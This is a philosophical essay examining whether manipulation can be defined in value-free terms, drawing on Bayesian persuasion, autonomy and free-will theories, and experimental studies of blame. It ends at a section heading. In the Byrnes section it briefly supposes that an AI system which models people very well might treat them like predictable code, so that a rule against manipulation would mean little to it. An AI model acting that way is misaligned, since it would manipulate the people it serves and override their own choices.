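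When the judge sees a flag, she correctly believes that the probability of guilt is 50%. She would make the same decision however anyone described the result to her. She could protect herself by convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 90%, which would limit the prosecutor to convictions in 33.3% of cases, barely above the share of defendants who are guilty. But whether she should require 50% or 90% depends on how much worse it is to jail an innocent person than to free a guilty one, which consistency doesn't determine.

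More information is not always in the prosecutor's interest, either. If the judge had started out 60% sure of guilt, she would have convicted everybody without any investigation, so the prosecutor would have done best to find out nothing.

### What the judge should have been told

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the prosecutor's aim as "manipulating her action", but economists can use the word without meaning it as criticism. Most of the definitions that try to avoid values don't count what he does as manipulation. The influence isn't hidden, the judge deliberates, and she has no false beliefs or unfitting feelings. A definition based on the influencer's aim can count it, because the prosecutor doesn't care whether his evidence shows the judge the truth as long as she convicts. But a defence lawyer who looks only for evidence that helps her client doesn't care about that either, and few people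 think she is manipulating the court just by doing her job.

We could ask whether the prosecutor leaves the judge worse off. With his investigation, she gives the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, since she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. With no investigation, she would acquit everyone and also be right in 70 cases. His evidence therefore changes 60 verdicts but leaves her no more or less accurate than she would be without it. Compared with an investigation that reveals the truth, she gives 30 more wrong verdicts, all of which send innocent people to jail.

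To criticize the prosecutor, we therefore have to say that he owed the judge a better investigation. This is easy to believe if a better one would have cost the same, but less obvious if it would have been very expensive or required the police to search the homes of a hundred people, most of them innocent. These are disagreements about what a prosecutor should do, and knowing that the judge reasoned flawlessly doesn't help us resolve them.

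The same problem arises outside court. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply their model to lobbying groups that fund studies to influence politicians, and to sellers who decide what customers can learn from a free trial. A group might fund the kind of study most likely to produce a result just good enough to win a vote. Whether this is fair depends on what politicians are entitled to expect from a study when they know who funded it. The same question applies even to purely informative labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that printing nutrition facts on food may lead people to choose by health rather than taste. To call that selection of facts fair, we have to think shoppers ought to hear about health.

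### Conventions about disclosure

Defenders of value-free definitions can reasonably reply that convention often settles what an audience may expect, and that conventions are social facts. A sociologist can find out what people disclose in court, in shops and at the poker table without approving of it. Selecting information could then count as manipulative only if it breaks a convention that the audience relies on. The defence lawyer keeps to the convention for defence lawyers, but an independent expert breaks the convention for experts by ordering the prosecutor's favourite test when the court has asked for the best one available. This explains why we judge them differently even if both order the same test.

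The proposal works less well if the convention is a bad one. Suppose landlords in some town never mention planned demolitions, and locals know to ask at the town hall. A newcomer asks whether a flat is quiet, and the landlord truthfully replies that the noisy family upstairs will be gone by spring, but doesn't mention that the building will be demolished by then too. He has done nothing unusual by the town's convention, but most people would say that he manipulated her, and that the convention helped him do it.

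A defender could answer that the newcomer relied on the convention where she came from, where landlords do mention such things. That answer gives the right result here, but it would also let a tourist accuse every trader in a bazaar of manipulation because he expected fixed prices. If we think the newcomer's expectation was reasonable and the tourist's wasn't, we are judging which expectations people are entitled to have.

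Written rules and actual practice can also differ. A country's code of conduct might tell prosecutors to seek the truth, while all of them choose investigations that maximize convictions and every judge knows it. Both the code and the practice are facts. The prosecutors are manipulating the judges by the standard of the code, but not by the standard of the practice. If the practice sets the standard, a reformer who calls it manipulative is using the word incorrectly until she changes the practice. A defender of that standard might accept this and point out that she can still call the practice unjust, since half the people it convicts on a flag are innocent. This is a fair answer about the judges, who know about the practice, but it doesn't help the newcomer, who didn't know.

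A more careful proposal would count only conventions that the audience would accept if they understood them. Poker players accept bluffing, but the newcomer wouldn't accept the landlords' silence. Whether people would accept a convention is a factual question, so an observer could apply this test without judging the landlords himself. But tenants who have lived in the town all their lives may say the silence is fine because they have never known anything else. If we trust their answer, the landlords can make their own conduct acceptable by keeping it up for long enough. If we don't, we need some way to tell whether the tenants' acceptance is really their own.

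## What makes a choice a person's own?

The tenants who see nothing wrong with their landlords' silence may have made up their own minds about it, or the landlords may in effect have done it for them. People often describe manipulation as replacing another person's choice with one's own. If we could say, without using value words, what makes a choice a person's own, we could define manipulation as influence that leads the target to act on a choice that isn't hers.

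Philosophers who write about autonomy ask when people govern their lives by their own values, while those who write about free will ask when people are responsible for what they do. The free will writers imagine cases much stranger than guilt trips, in which somebody reprograms most of a person's mind, for instance by brain surgery or magic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "global manipulation" and says that few people have explored how it relates to the everyday kind. The strange cases are useful because whoever invents one can stipulate every relevant fact, so any remaining disagreement can't be about what happened.

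### Frankfurt's two levels of desire

Harry Frankfurt proposed a simple factual account in 1971. People have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that desire. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own" (Frankfurt's phrase, quoted in course notes from Pomona College). On this account, a choice is a person's own if they want to act on the desire behind it.

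An observer can apply this test without any opinion about drugs. It also fits one version of the guilt trip, in which the father buys his daughter the car while wishing that guilt didn't have such power over him. But Othello embraces his desire for revenge, so on Frankfurt's account the killing is fully his own choice, even though nobody doubts that Iago manipulated him. The unwilling addict acts on a desire that isn't his own, although nobody has manipulated him. We could exclude the addict by requiring that another person be responsible for the desire. Including Othello is harder, because the way his desires fit together doesn't show that Iago influenced them.

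Someone can also implant the higher desire. Todd imagines neuroscientists who use a chip in Jones's brain to make him want to rob a store. To meet Frankfurt's condition, they also make him want to be moved by that desire. Jones now robs the store with the will he wants to have. Requiring a third level of desire wouldn't help, since the neuroscientists could implant that too.

Robert Kane makes a similar objection using *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community whose founder conditions everybody from childhood to want only what they can have. Nobody there threatens or punishes anyone, and the citizens are thoroughly satisfied with themselves. Kane says their wills are still not their own, because their conditioners created their purposes (quoted in McKenna, *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*).

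According to De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, Frankfurt accepted that how autonomous a choice is does not depend on where the conditions that led to it came from. This keeps his account free of value judgements, and it may be right about responsibility. But we can't use it to tell who has been manipulated, because that depends partly on where a desire came from.

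### Accounts that look at the past

Gerald Dworkin thought that endorsing one's desires was only half of autonomy. The other half, which he called procedural independence, requires that the endorsement itself did not come about through influences such as hypnosis, coercive persuasion or manipulation. This deals with Jones, but it also creates a circle for anyone who wants to define manipulation by ownership:

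1. An influence is manipulation if it leaves the target with a choice that isn't her own.
2. A choice is her own if she endorses the desire behind it and nobody manipulated her into endorsing it.
3. So to find out whether an influence is manipulation, we must already know whether it is manipulation.

Dworkin saw that he needed a principled way to distinguish influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them. A list of forbidden techniques would avoid the circularity, but it would define manipulation by its mechanism, without needing the idea of ownership. "Subvert" and "improve" also imply a standard of good thinking.

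Alfred Mele tries to describe the difference in psychological terms. In one of his examples, Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he liked torturing animals but had some misgivings, so he deliberately trained himself out of them. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth. One night, while she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds it fits everything she now cares about, and she kills him that afternoon.

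Chuck and Sally have similar values and reasoning abilities when they kill, yet many people think only Chuck is responsible. Mele's explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacities for controlling her own mental life, whereas Chuck used his. This explanation isn't circular, because we can find out whether a process bypassed someone's capacities without first deciding whether it was manipulation.

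The explanation works less well for children. A two-year-old whose parents teach her to share acquires a value before she has much capacity to assess it, and so does a two-year-old whose parents teach her to obey the leader of their sect. Neither couple bypasses a capacity that the child already has. The cases might still differ because the sect stops its child from developing that capacity later, which psychologists could study. But a gentle sect might raise thoughtful adults who obey the leader for reasons they can explain.

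Mele himself gives a more extreme case. The goddess Diana knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe. She uses this knowledge to create a fertilized egg that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing 30 years later. De Marco and Cyr point out that an account based on bypassing can't distinguish Ernie from anyone else whose actions follow from the past and the laws of nature, because nobody bypasses his capacities once he has them.

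Mele's account also has the same trouble with everyday manipulation as the definition by bypassed deliberation. It describes Sally's case well, but Othello, the father and the surgeon's patient all deliberate, so the account would usually count their choices as their own.

### Would she disown the desire?

In 1991, John Christman offered another way to avoid the circularity. On his account, a desire is roughly a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must be able to think about this with minimal rationality, without deceiving herself and without anything inhibiting her reflection. In later work, he asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire in light of its history.

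The test gives sensible results in many cases. A man who learns that advertisements gave him his taste for an expensive watch by playing on his fear of looking poor may want to be rid of that taste. Another man may learn that he loves the piano because his mother bribed him with sweets to practise, and be grateful to her. An observer can apply the test to both men without judging whether watches or pianos are worth wanting.

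Sally's case is harder. If somebody tells her about the psychologists the next morning, she may say they did her a favour, because they also erased the values that would have made her object. We could go by her view from the night before, when she would have been horrified. But De Marco and Cyr mention that new parents and religious converts sometimes change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. Some of them would have been horrified beforehand too, and we don't usually conclude that a convert's faith or a mother's devotion isn't their own.

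Lena, a hypothetical woman, grew up in a community like Walden Two. Her teachers conditioned her to want a quiet life and to admire the conditioning. As an adult, she watches films of the training sessions and approves of the training. Under Christman's test, her desire for a quiet life is her own unless something inhibits her reflection.

Suppose Lena's teachers made her panic whenever she thought critically about the community. Then her approval doesn't count under the test, and the grounds are factual, since a psychologist could observe that she reasons normally about other subjects and breaks down on this one. But suppose the training caused no such panic. Lena reads the community's critics calmly, sees the force of some of their arguments, and still concludes that a quiet life is best and that the training was worth it. Nothing obviously inhibits her, and she reaches that conclusion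 because her teachers gave her the standards by which she judges them.

Christman could say that Lena's desire is then her own. That is consistent, but it means that conditioning no longer threatens ownership once it is thorough enough. He could instead say that a person's standards must be independent of the process she is judging. But a woman whose parents raised her to be honest, and who is glad that they did, also judges her upbringing by standards it gave her. If we count her approval and not Lena's, we need some other difference between her parents and Lena's teachers. An obvious candidate is that honesty is a better thing to teach, which is a value judgement.

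The test can also let a person disown too much. A proud man may reject his love of opera when he discovers that his wife took him to his first one to get him to like it. Whether he rejects it is a matter of fact, but it is odd if his pride alone determines whether she manipulated him.

Aylsworth uses a similar idea to judge which manipulation is objectionable, rather than to define manipulation. In an argument about persuasive advertising, he holds that it can be justifiable for an advertiser to manipulate people's desires if they accept, or would accept, the process that produced those desires. This isn't circular, because the test doesn't define manipulation, but it does require some other way to identify it.

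### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom tries to show with his four-case argument that no factual account of this kind can succeed. He uses it against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true and the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The same argument also challenges any attempt to distinguish manipulation from upbringing by asking whose choice it was.

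In each case, Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states by remote control. Just before he starts to think about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He would not have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often, though not always, reasons egoistically. They do nothing further, and in these circumstances his reasoning leads him to kill her.
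3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in the same way when he was too young to prevent or change it.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true, and he turned out equally egoistic.

Pereboom sets up every case so that Plum meets the conditions compatibilists have proposed for freedom. He acts in character and not from an irresistible desire. He wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. He would respond to different reasons in a sane and regular way, and he can generally control his behaviour in the light of moral reasons.

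Pereboom then compares each case with the next. Most people think Plum is not responsible in the first case. The second differs mainly in that the neuroscientists did their work decades earlier, and it is hard to see why a delay should make him responsible. In the third, parents and neighbours replace the neuroscientists, but Plum had no more control over his training than over his programming. In the fourth, nobody in particular aimed at the result and the causes are more ordinary still, but they determine what he does just as fully. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of the cases, and that the best explanation is that factors beyond his control determined his decision.

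If he is right, Plum's choice is no more his own after a normal childhood than when somebody is pressing a button. We could still tell the two cases apart by how the choice came about, but not by whether it was Plum's own.

### McKenna's reply, and the search for a difference

Michael McKenna recommends what he calls the hard-line reply, resisting the claim that Plum is unfree even in the first case. He advises other compatibilists against relying on small defects in Pereboom's stories, because an opponent can usually fix the defect and present the story again.

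McKenna runs the argument in reverse, starting from the fourth case. There, Plum is like anyone we might meet. He can feel remorse, resentment and gratitude, and he had a normal moral education. Someone who is undecided about determinism shouldn't assume either that he is responsible or that he isn't. If no relevant difference separates each case from the next, she should stay undecided about the first case too. McKenna claims only that it is then *not clear* that the manipulated Plum is unfree. He admits that our discomfort with the neuroscientists is some reason to think Plum is unfree.

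The two philosophers disagree about whether Plum is free, but for the purposes of this argument both accept that he is as free in the first case as in the fourth. So ownership doesn't distinguish manipulation from upbringing on McKenna's view either. A follower of McKenna who objects to what the neuroscientists did must say that they wronged Plum in some way other than taking away his choice, perhaps by using him to get rid of White.

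McKenna has suggested elsewhere that people manipulated in mid-life are fully responsible for what they do next, but are responsible for fewer things. On this view, Chuck is to blame for the killing and for having made himself a killer, while Sally is to blame only for the killing. This is a factual difference between them, but it doesn't help with Plum's third and fourth cases, since few people choose their early training.

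The other reply, the soft line, is to find a relevant difference between the cases. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, finds one between the first and second cases. He relies on the idea of a mask, which stops an ability or tendency from showing as it normally would but leaves it intact. A glass in bubble wrap is still fragile. A paramedic in handcuffs still knows how to save a patient who can't breathe, but we don't blame him for failing to do so unless the handcuffs are his own fault.

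Turyn argues that the neuroscientists' button partly masks Plum's ability to decide based on reasons. Plum still reaches a decision, but his ability contributes less to it than it normally would. Turyn compares him to a swimmer whom a strong current carries along the route she would have swum anyway. He says determinism is not a mask, because if it were, the fragility of every glass that survives a fall would also be masked. Turyn accepts that Plum is responsible in the second case, because nothing there interferes with his abilities.

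This difference is a matter of fact, and it separates interfering with a grown man's reasoning from forming his character in the first place. But it doesn't fully separate manipulation from ordinary influence, because it treats programming a baby to become an egoist and raising Lena to admire her conditioners as being as innocent as ordinary upbringing.

Turyn's account also relies on a baseline. Turyn says that the button interferes with the ordinary chain of causes that would have led from Plum's deliberation to his decision. But a friend who tells the woman with the lease about a demolition also changes how she would have decided. We can answer that she uses the news in her reasoning, whereas the button disrupts Plum's. That seems right about the button. For the father, we have to decide whether he reasons with his guilt or whether it gets in the way of his reasoning. Turyn counts stress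 and depression as masks in some circumstances, so guilt could be one too, but probably not if the father deserves to feel it.

In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff goes further than Turyn and argues that an agent under direct control isn't exercising intentional agency at all. This would sharply separate the button from upbringing. But the daughter's father buys the car intentionally, and Othello kills Desdemona intentionally, so the distinction wouldn't help with their cases.

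Other soft-line replies focus on the manipulator, holding that Plum isn't responsible because his action carries out somebody else's plan. This seems closer to what people mean when they complain about manipulation. The standard objection uses stories with no manipulator. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses this objection and several newer ones. In one such story, Natalie is as kind as Sally was, and a freak electromagnetic storm gives her the same murderous values overnight. If Natalie isn't responsible, the presence of a planner can't be what excuses Sally.

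Natalie's case is less of a problem for a definition of manipulation, though. We can say that neither woman's choice was her own, but that only Sally was manipulated, because only in her case did someone bring this about. But then the planner distinguishes manipulation from accidents, and we still need to know what makes a choice a person's own. If a plan were enough by itself to make influence manipulative, parents who carefully planned to raise a generous child would be manipulating her every time she gave something away as an adult.

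### Buss on what manipulators leave alone

In 2005 Sarah Buss questioned whether manipulation usually damages autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her argument into two parts. First, manipulators normally depend on a person's ability to choose rather than taking it away, because their plans require the target to make up her own mind in the way they expect. Second, an autonomous person would not reject all such influence. Manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life and are often harmless or even valuable. Her best example is falling in love, which often involves, and may even need, a good deal of behaviour that we could fairly call manipulation.

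Suppose a man who has recently met a woman pretends to be calmer than he is, waits a day before answering her messages and chooses a restaurant for its flattering light. She would probably not mind learning this a year later, so her affection for him would be her own by Christman's test. Either he has not manipulated her, or people can own desires that manipulation gives them, in which case ownership cannot define manipulation.

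In reply to the first part of the argument, the encyclopedia suggests that we could understand autonomy as something false beliefs and pressure can reduce. Othello may keep his values and his powers of reasoning, but he wants to punish a guilty wife, and Iago's lies make him kill an innocent one. Someone who can't pursue his own ends effectively is plausibly less autonomous in one sense. A defender can reply to the second part that an autonomous person would accept only the innocent forms of manipulation, and that the wrongful ones still attack her autonomy. Martin and Strudler also disagree with Buss, in *Much Ado About Truth*, about how far autonomy explains what is wrong with deception.

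The reply about Othello is good, but it changes the meaning of autonomy. Autonomy now depends on how well a person's actions achieve what she wants, so a traveller with an out-of-date map loses some too. Manipulation can also increase autonomy in this sense. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that widens her choice of careers and improves her critical reflection. A defender can say that the student loses autonomy briefly and gains more later. But to establish the brief loss, we have to show what was wrong with how she chose the class, and we can't show that from her later success in getting what she wants.

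The second reply has a simpler weakness. If only *wrongful* manipulation attacks autonomy, we need to know which cases are wrongful before we can use autonomy to find them.

### Byrnes and the uncaused will

Steven Byrnes, who surveyed formal definitions and found none he could use, suggested in 2026 that these accounts may fail because the everyday idea of a person's own choice isn't coherent.

Byrnes thinks people intuitively picture a decision as coming from a self whose will has no cause behind it. When something happens, we trace the chain of causes back until we reach such a will and stop there. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the chain seems to pass through you and end at Bob, so pressing it seems to be Bob's doing. On this hypothesis, saying that someone manipulated Ahmed means that Ahmed's act traces back to another person's will rather than his own.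 He thinks judgements of blame work the same way, which is why we hold someone responsible for a bank robbery if he brainwashed another person into wanting to commit it.

But wills do have causes, and Byrnes observes that learning about the causes of our own behaviour can make us feel less free. Someone who knows that a hormone from her empty stomach is making her want food may feel slightly like a puppet. He concludes that the better we can model a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether we are manipulating her or letting her decide. He worries that an AI system that understood people very well would see them roughly as a programmer sees her code, as something that responds predictably to whatever one does to it, so a rule against manipulation would mean little to the system.

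He adds that our feelings about a motive affect where we think it comes from. We tend to treat welcome motives as part of ourselves and unwelcome ones as urges that interfere with us. This would explain why the husband whose wife nags him into seeing a doctor feels that the decision was his own once the doctor has found something. It also suggests that calling a choice one's own involves a value judgement, at least the person's judgement of his motives.

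Compatibilists answer the main claim by arguing that we can trace an act back to a person even if the chain of causes doesn't start with them. When a woman finds a wallet and returns it, her honesty explains what she did. Her parents may explain her honesty, but she is still the one who returned the wallet. The act is still hers even if her friends were certain she would do it because they know what she is like. Stuart Armstrong similarly thought that the freedom of the Soviet officer Petrov shouldn't depend on how much someone else knows about him.

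This answer seems right about prediction. Knowing what somebody will do is different from arranging it, and a system that can do both may still do only one. The answer is less complete about Bob's button, where it has to explain why the chain goes back past you to Bob but stops at the honest woman instead of continuing to her parents. A compatibilist can say that Bob gave you a false belief, while the parents gave their daughter a value she endorses. These are facts, but earlier definitions used the same facts, and they don't clearly settle Lena's case.

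Readers made a related objection under Byrnes's post. One pointed out that engineers can tell what a system is controlling for by measuring how it corrects errors, without assuming that its goal is uncaused. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room even though somebody set it. "Wanting" could have a sound scientific meaning in the same way. Byrnes replied that a muddled everyday concept can overlap with a clear technical one, and he saw no point in arguing about whether the first is "really" the second. He mentioned that Daniel Dennett defended a compatibilist account of free will in a 1984 book, then wondered in a new preface in 2015 whether he should have abandoned the term instead.

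That is a fair reply to the objection, but it limits what we can conclude from Byrnes's hypothesis. If a clear concept might capture most of what people care about when they complain of manipulation, confusion in the everyday concept is no reason to think that nobody will find a clear one. His hypothesis is also about how people think, and he supports it with introspection and examples. He says that these intuitions about free will are partly specific to mainstream Western culture. If so, we should expect people elsewhere to judge some cases of manipulation differently, which researchers could test.

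### Choices that were never settled

Byrnes raises another difficulty that doesn't depend on free will. All these accounts compare an influence with something the person already has, such as a desire, a set of values or a way of judging her own history. But people often don't know what they want in the long run, and what they come to want depends on what happens to them. One reader concluded that if someone's wants aren't yet defined, we can't clearly distinguish helping her do what she wants from getting her to do what we want.

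Zaire, the marketing expert who keeps seeing advertisements for baby products, may be in this position. Suppose that if she has a child, she will be glad of it and think her doubts about staying childless were wise. If she doesn't, she will be just as glad and think she was sensible to ignore the advertisements. In both futures she knows exactly what influenced her and disowns none of it. Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts would count either choice as her own, so we can't use them to decide whether the advertisers manipulated her in the first future, or whether a brother who talked her out of having a child manipulated her in the second.

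Another reader compared the problem to guiding a busload of strangers on a short trip around Italy as their translator. Even if the translator could read all their minds, there might be no single route they would all prefer on reflection, and where they go first affects where they want to go next. A third reader suggested combining all the ways a person's values might develop, so that no single path determines the result. But some of those paths go through Lena's community or Sally's operation, and that reader granted that we need values to decide which paths should count.

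We could instead ask Zaire how she wants to make up her mind. Byrnes suggests that when people object to manipulation, they are partly expressing a preference about how they discover what they want. Zaire may say she wants to decide after talking to friends with and without children, and without input from anyone who sells nappies. That preference is a fact about her, and an advertiser who knows about it and carries on is disregarding it, whatever she chooses. But many people have never thought about how they want to make up their minds, and if nobody asks Zaire until she has been seeing the advertisements for a year, the advertisements may have influenced that preference too.

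## What experiments show about ordinary judgements

Philosophers who ask whether Zaire's choice is her own mostly rely on their own sense of what the words mean, as Byrnes does when he describes how people think about their motives. But claims about how people use words like "forced" and "free" are psychological claims. Experimenters can test them by telling people short stories that differ in one respect and asking whether somebody in the story was forced, acted freely or deserves blame. If people apply these words on the basis of facts alone, their answers shouldn't change when the act becomes morally worse but the pressure on the person stays the same.

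### The captain in the storm

Aristotle describes a captain who can save his ship from a storm only by throwing something overboard, and calls this act mixed but closer to voluntary. In *Moral Judgments and Intuitions about Freedom*, Phillips and Knobe (2009) gave versions of this story to 52 people at a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina. Half read that the captain threw his wife's expensive cargo into the sea, and half read that he threw his wife. They then rated whether the captain "was forced" to do it, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average rating was 4.6 for the cargo and 1.9 for the wife, although the storm and the weight of the ship were the same in both stories.

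The figure of 4.6 is only a little above the midpoint, so people roughly shared Aristotle's view that the cargo is a mixed case. But the difference between the stories is large and doesn't seem to be due to chance. In a later experiment with 116 people, the average rating for whether the storm forced the men on board to act was 5.39 in the cargo story and 2.83 in the passenger story.

A defender of a value-free account can point out that the stories also differ in what the captain loses. Suppose he values drowning at −100, losing the cargo at −5 and losing his wife at −80. Throwing the cargo overboard leaves him 95 better off than drowning, but throwing his wife overboard leaves him only 20 better off. If being forced means having much more to lose by refusing than by giving in, the storm forces him less in the second story, and we can say so without judging him.

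Phillips and Knobe's next experiment makes this harder to believe. A hospital requires doctors to follow the chief of surgery's orders, and the chief orders a doctor to give a patient a drug. In one version, the doctor dislikes the patient and doesn't want her to recover, but knows the drug will cure her. In the other, he likes her and wants her to recover, but knows the drug will kill her. He obeys in both versions, though he doesn't want to. The 56 participants gave an average rating of 4.9 for "forced" when the drug cured her and 2.9 when it killed her.

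Killing a patient he likes would presumably be a greater loss to the doctor than curing one he dislikes, so the objection about losses still has some merit. Some participants may also have thought that no hospital's rules really require a doctor to obey an order to kill. That would be a factual reason for saying that nobody forced him, even if they reached it by thinking about what hospitals ought to require.

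Phillips and Knobe's explanation is that people think someone acts freely if other options were open to him, and that an option seems more open when it is morally right. The captain could have kept the cargo and let the ship sink, but that seems so foolish that people don't count it as an option. They do count refusing to drown his wife, even though the ship would sink then too. In a third experiment, 60 people rated the statement that the doctor "did not really have the option" of withholding the drug. The average rating was 5.5 when the drug cured the patient and 2.9 when it killed her.

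The explanation may also account for an older finding about milder pressure. Reeder and Spores (1983) told people about a man in a pizza parlour whose date asks him either to put money in a charity box or to steal the money already there. He does as she asks. People gave him little credit for donating but readily condemned him for stealing. Phillips and Knobe suggest that people see refusing as an option mainly when refusing is right.

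In Alan Wertheimer's test for coercion, the demand can affect whether someone has a reasonable alternative. The experiments suggest that ordinary speakers reason similarly when they decide whether to say that someone was forced.

### Forcing and being forced

If a captain forces a sailor to do something, then the sailor was forced to do it. Young and Phillips (2011), in *The paradox of moral focus*, tested whether people judge consistently with this. In their version of the storm, the captain orders a sailor to throw either cargo or passengers overboard. Some participants said how far the captain forced the sailor, and others said how far the sailor "was forced". The two groups gave similar answers about the cargo, but when the order was to throw passengers overboard, those asked about the captain attributed more force.

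The hospital story gave a similar result. People were more inclined to say the chief forced the doctor when the drug killed the patient than when it cured her. They were less inclined to say the doctor was forced when the patient died, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The pattern also appeared in a story about war crimes, where the average rating was 5.54 for whether a commander forced his soldiers to torture prisoners and 4.53 for whether the soldiers were forced to.

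Young and Phillips call this a paradox, in which X forces Y but Y is not forced by X. That seems too strong for the war-crimes figures, since both averages are above the midpoint of the scale. On average, people agreed with both statements, but agreed less with the one that said the soldiers were forced. The difference is still odd, because the two statements describe the same event.

One proposed explanation is that people are looking for someone to blame. People thinking about the captain can blame him more easily if he used a lot of force, while people thinking about the sailor can blame him more easily if he could have refused. Two further experiments support this. In one, the chief didn't know what the drug would do, and ratings of how far he forced the doctor no longer differed significantly between the fatal and curative versions, although only 37 people took part. In the other, everyone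 was asked whether the captain forced the sailor to throw the passengers overboard, but the story was told mainly about the captain in one version and mainly about the sailor in the other. The average rating was 5.11 for the captain version and 3.96 for the sailor version.

Young and Phillips also asked 83 people both questions. The averages still differed (4.84 for the captain forcing the sailor and 4.16 for the sailor being forced), but about half of the people (43) gave the same answer to both. About a third (29) rated the captain's forcing higher, as expected, and 11 rated it lower.

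### Why a manipulated person seems less free

Manipulation seldom leaves people feeling that they had no option, so judgements about force are only indirect evidence about it. Other experiments use cases like those in the debate about free will. In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada 2011), 240 people read about Bill, who hates Mrs. White, kills her after careful thought and wholeheartedly endorses having done it. Half of them learned that a scientist, Dr. Z, had taken Bill from an orphanage and secretly raised him to want her dead. The other half learned that Dr. Z had planned to do this, but a family adopted Bill instead, and he came to hate Mrs. White by chance.

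Among those who read about the chance version, 91% agreed that Bill killed her "of his own free will". Only 36% agreed when Dr. Z had carried out his plan. This could be because Dr. Z, not Bill, was the ultimate source of Bill's desires, as philosophers like Derk Pereboom would expect. Or it could be because people assumed that such an upbringing had damaged Bill's ability to think and choose.

Sripada asked people whether Bill had acted on false information, whether he knew that killing was wrong, and whether the killing reflected the kind of person he was "deep down inside". People who thought that Bill was misinformed, or that his deeper self didn't want to kill, were much more likely to say he lacked free will. In Sripada's statistical model, these two beliefs accounted for 82% of the effect of the manipulation, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant.

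He then gave 120 other people the manipulation story with an extra paragraph, which said that Bill had learned the difference between right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs. White and had core values that permitted killing her. Of these, 66% said he killed her of his own free will. The extra facts made up 30 of the 55 percentage points lost to the manipulation. This is some support for Michael McKenna's hard-line reply to Pereboom, since most people called a thoroughly manipulated man free once they knew these facts about his mind. The result also suggests that many people would accept Lena's choice as her own if the teachers who conditioned her to want a quiet life had told her the truth.

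The evidence about false information is better than the evidence about the deeper self. The extra paragraph reduced average agreement with the statements about ignorance and false information from 63% to 30%, but agreement with those about the deeper self fell only from 38% to 32%. Two of the three statements about the deeper self also mention Dr. Z. One says that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to", which is hard to believe if Dr. Z did nothing, and which comes close to saying that Bill wasn't free. We would therefore expect answers to it to correlate with answers about free will. In *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, Bjornsson mentions critics who had already objected to Sripada's earlier use of this kind of statistical model.

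It also isn't clear that judgements about the deeper self are factual. The story gives no evidence that Bill has gentler values underneath. Sripada suggests that readers of such stories may assume that a killer has deep attitudes against killing, because most people have them. But readers might also assume it because they think people are good at heart. An experimenter could test this by changing the story so that Dr. Z raises Bill to save Mrs. White's life. If people then said that the rescue expressed who Bill really was, their judgements about his deeper self would depend partly on what they admire.

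### Plans and pills

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw (2015) tested the effect of a manipulator's intention, which the manipulated person can't observe. In their story, the government of a small country destroys farm machinery and food stores, and hungry workers raid a village and kill people. Some of the 78 participants were told that the government had planned all this to start a war, and the others that it had destroyed the food by accident. The workers are equally hungry in both versions and don't know of any plan. But average agreement that the workers should be blamed was 5.32 after the accident and 4.35 when the government had planned the attack.

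An experiment with 334 people used a scenario in which a government always intended workers to raid a village. Participants blamed the workers slightly less when they raided the village in the plan (an average of 3.89) than when they raided a different one (4.27).

Phillips and Shaw used four different stories to test whether people blame the workers less because the wicked government takes most of the blame. They found that the change in blame was explained by how far people thought the manipulator had *made* the others act, and not by how wrongly they thought the manipulator had acted. This result is stronger in the later experiments than in the first one to examine it, where the statistics barely favoured the idea that judgements about causes affect blame over the reverse.

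The manipulator's intention is a fact, and it may change people's judgements by changing what they think caused the outcome. That would help philosophers who answer Pereboom by pointing to the manipulator's plan. Ordinary people seem to care whether anyone intended the result, even where a philosopher might see two people as equally unfree, such as Natalie, whose values changed because of an electromagnetic storm, and Sally, whose values psychologists changed. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports a similar finding from Feltz (2013), in which a brain tumour reduced judgements of responsibility less than a deliberate manipulator did. Feltz also tested Pereboom's four cases and found that people judged them significantly differently. Pereboom could answer that people ought to treat the cases alike, even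 if they don't.

In seven experiments, Murray and Lombrozo add one feature of manipulation at a time. An influencer may act by accident or on purpose, and may or may not foresee or intend what the other person does. If he intends it, he may bring it about by changing the other person's surroundings or by "bypassing" the other person's mind, for instance by implanting a desire. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he knocks a table over onto a man called Cedric. In the version without a manipulator, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded.

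Several of the features, including the mere intention to influence the other person, affected how responsible people thought he was. Bypassing his mind most reduced the responsibility they attributed to him. This fits Alfred Mele's explanation of why Sally isn't responsible for killing her neighbour. Whether an influence bypasses someone's mind is a matter of fact, but this difference doesn't cover everyday cases like Iago's.

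In these experiments, false information, the manipulator's intention and bypassing led people to excuse someone. It is less certain that conflict between an act and the person's deeper values does too. But the participants were asked about free will, causes and blame, and their answers don't settle whether someone was manipulated. Hungry workers may deserve less blame because of the government's plan even if "manipulated" is the wrong word for them, and a daughter can manipulate her father into buying a car without giving him any excuse.

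### Three explanations of the moral effect

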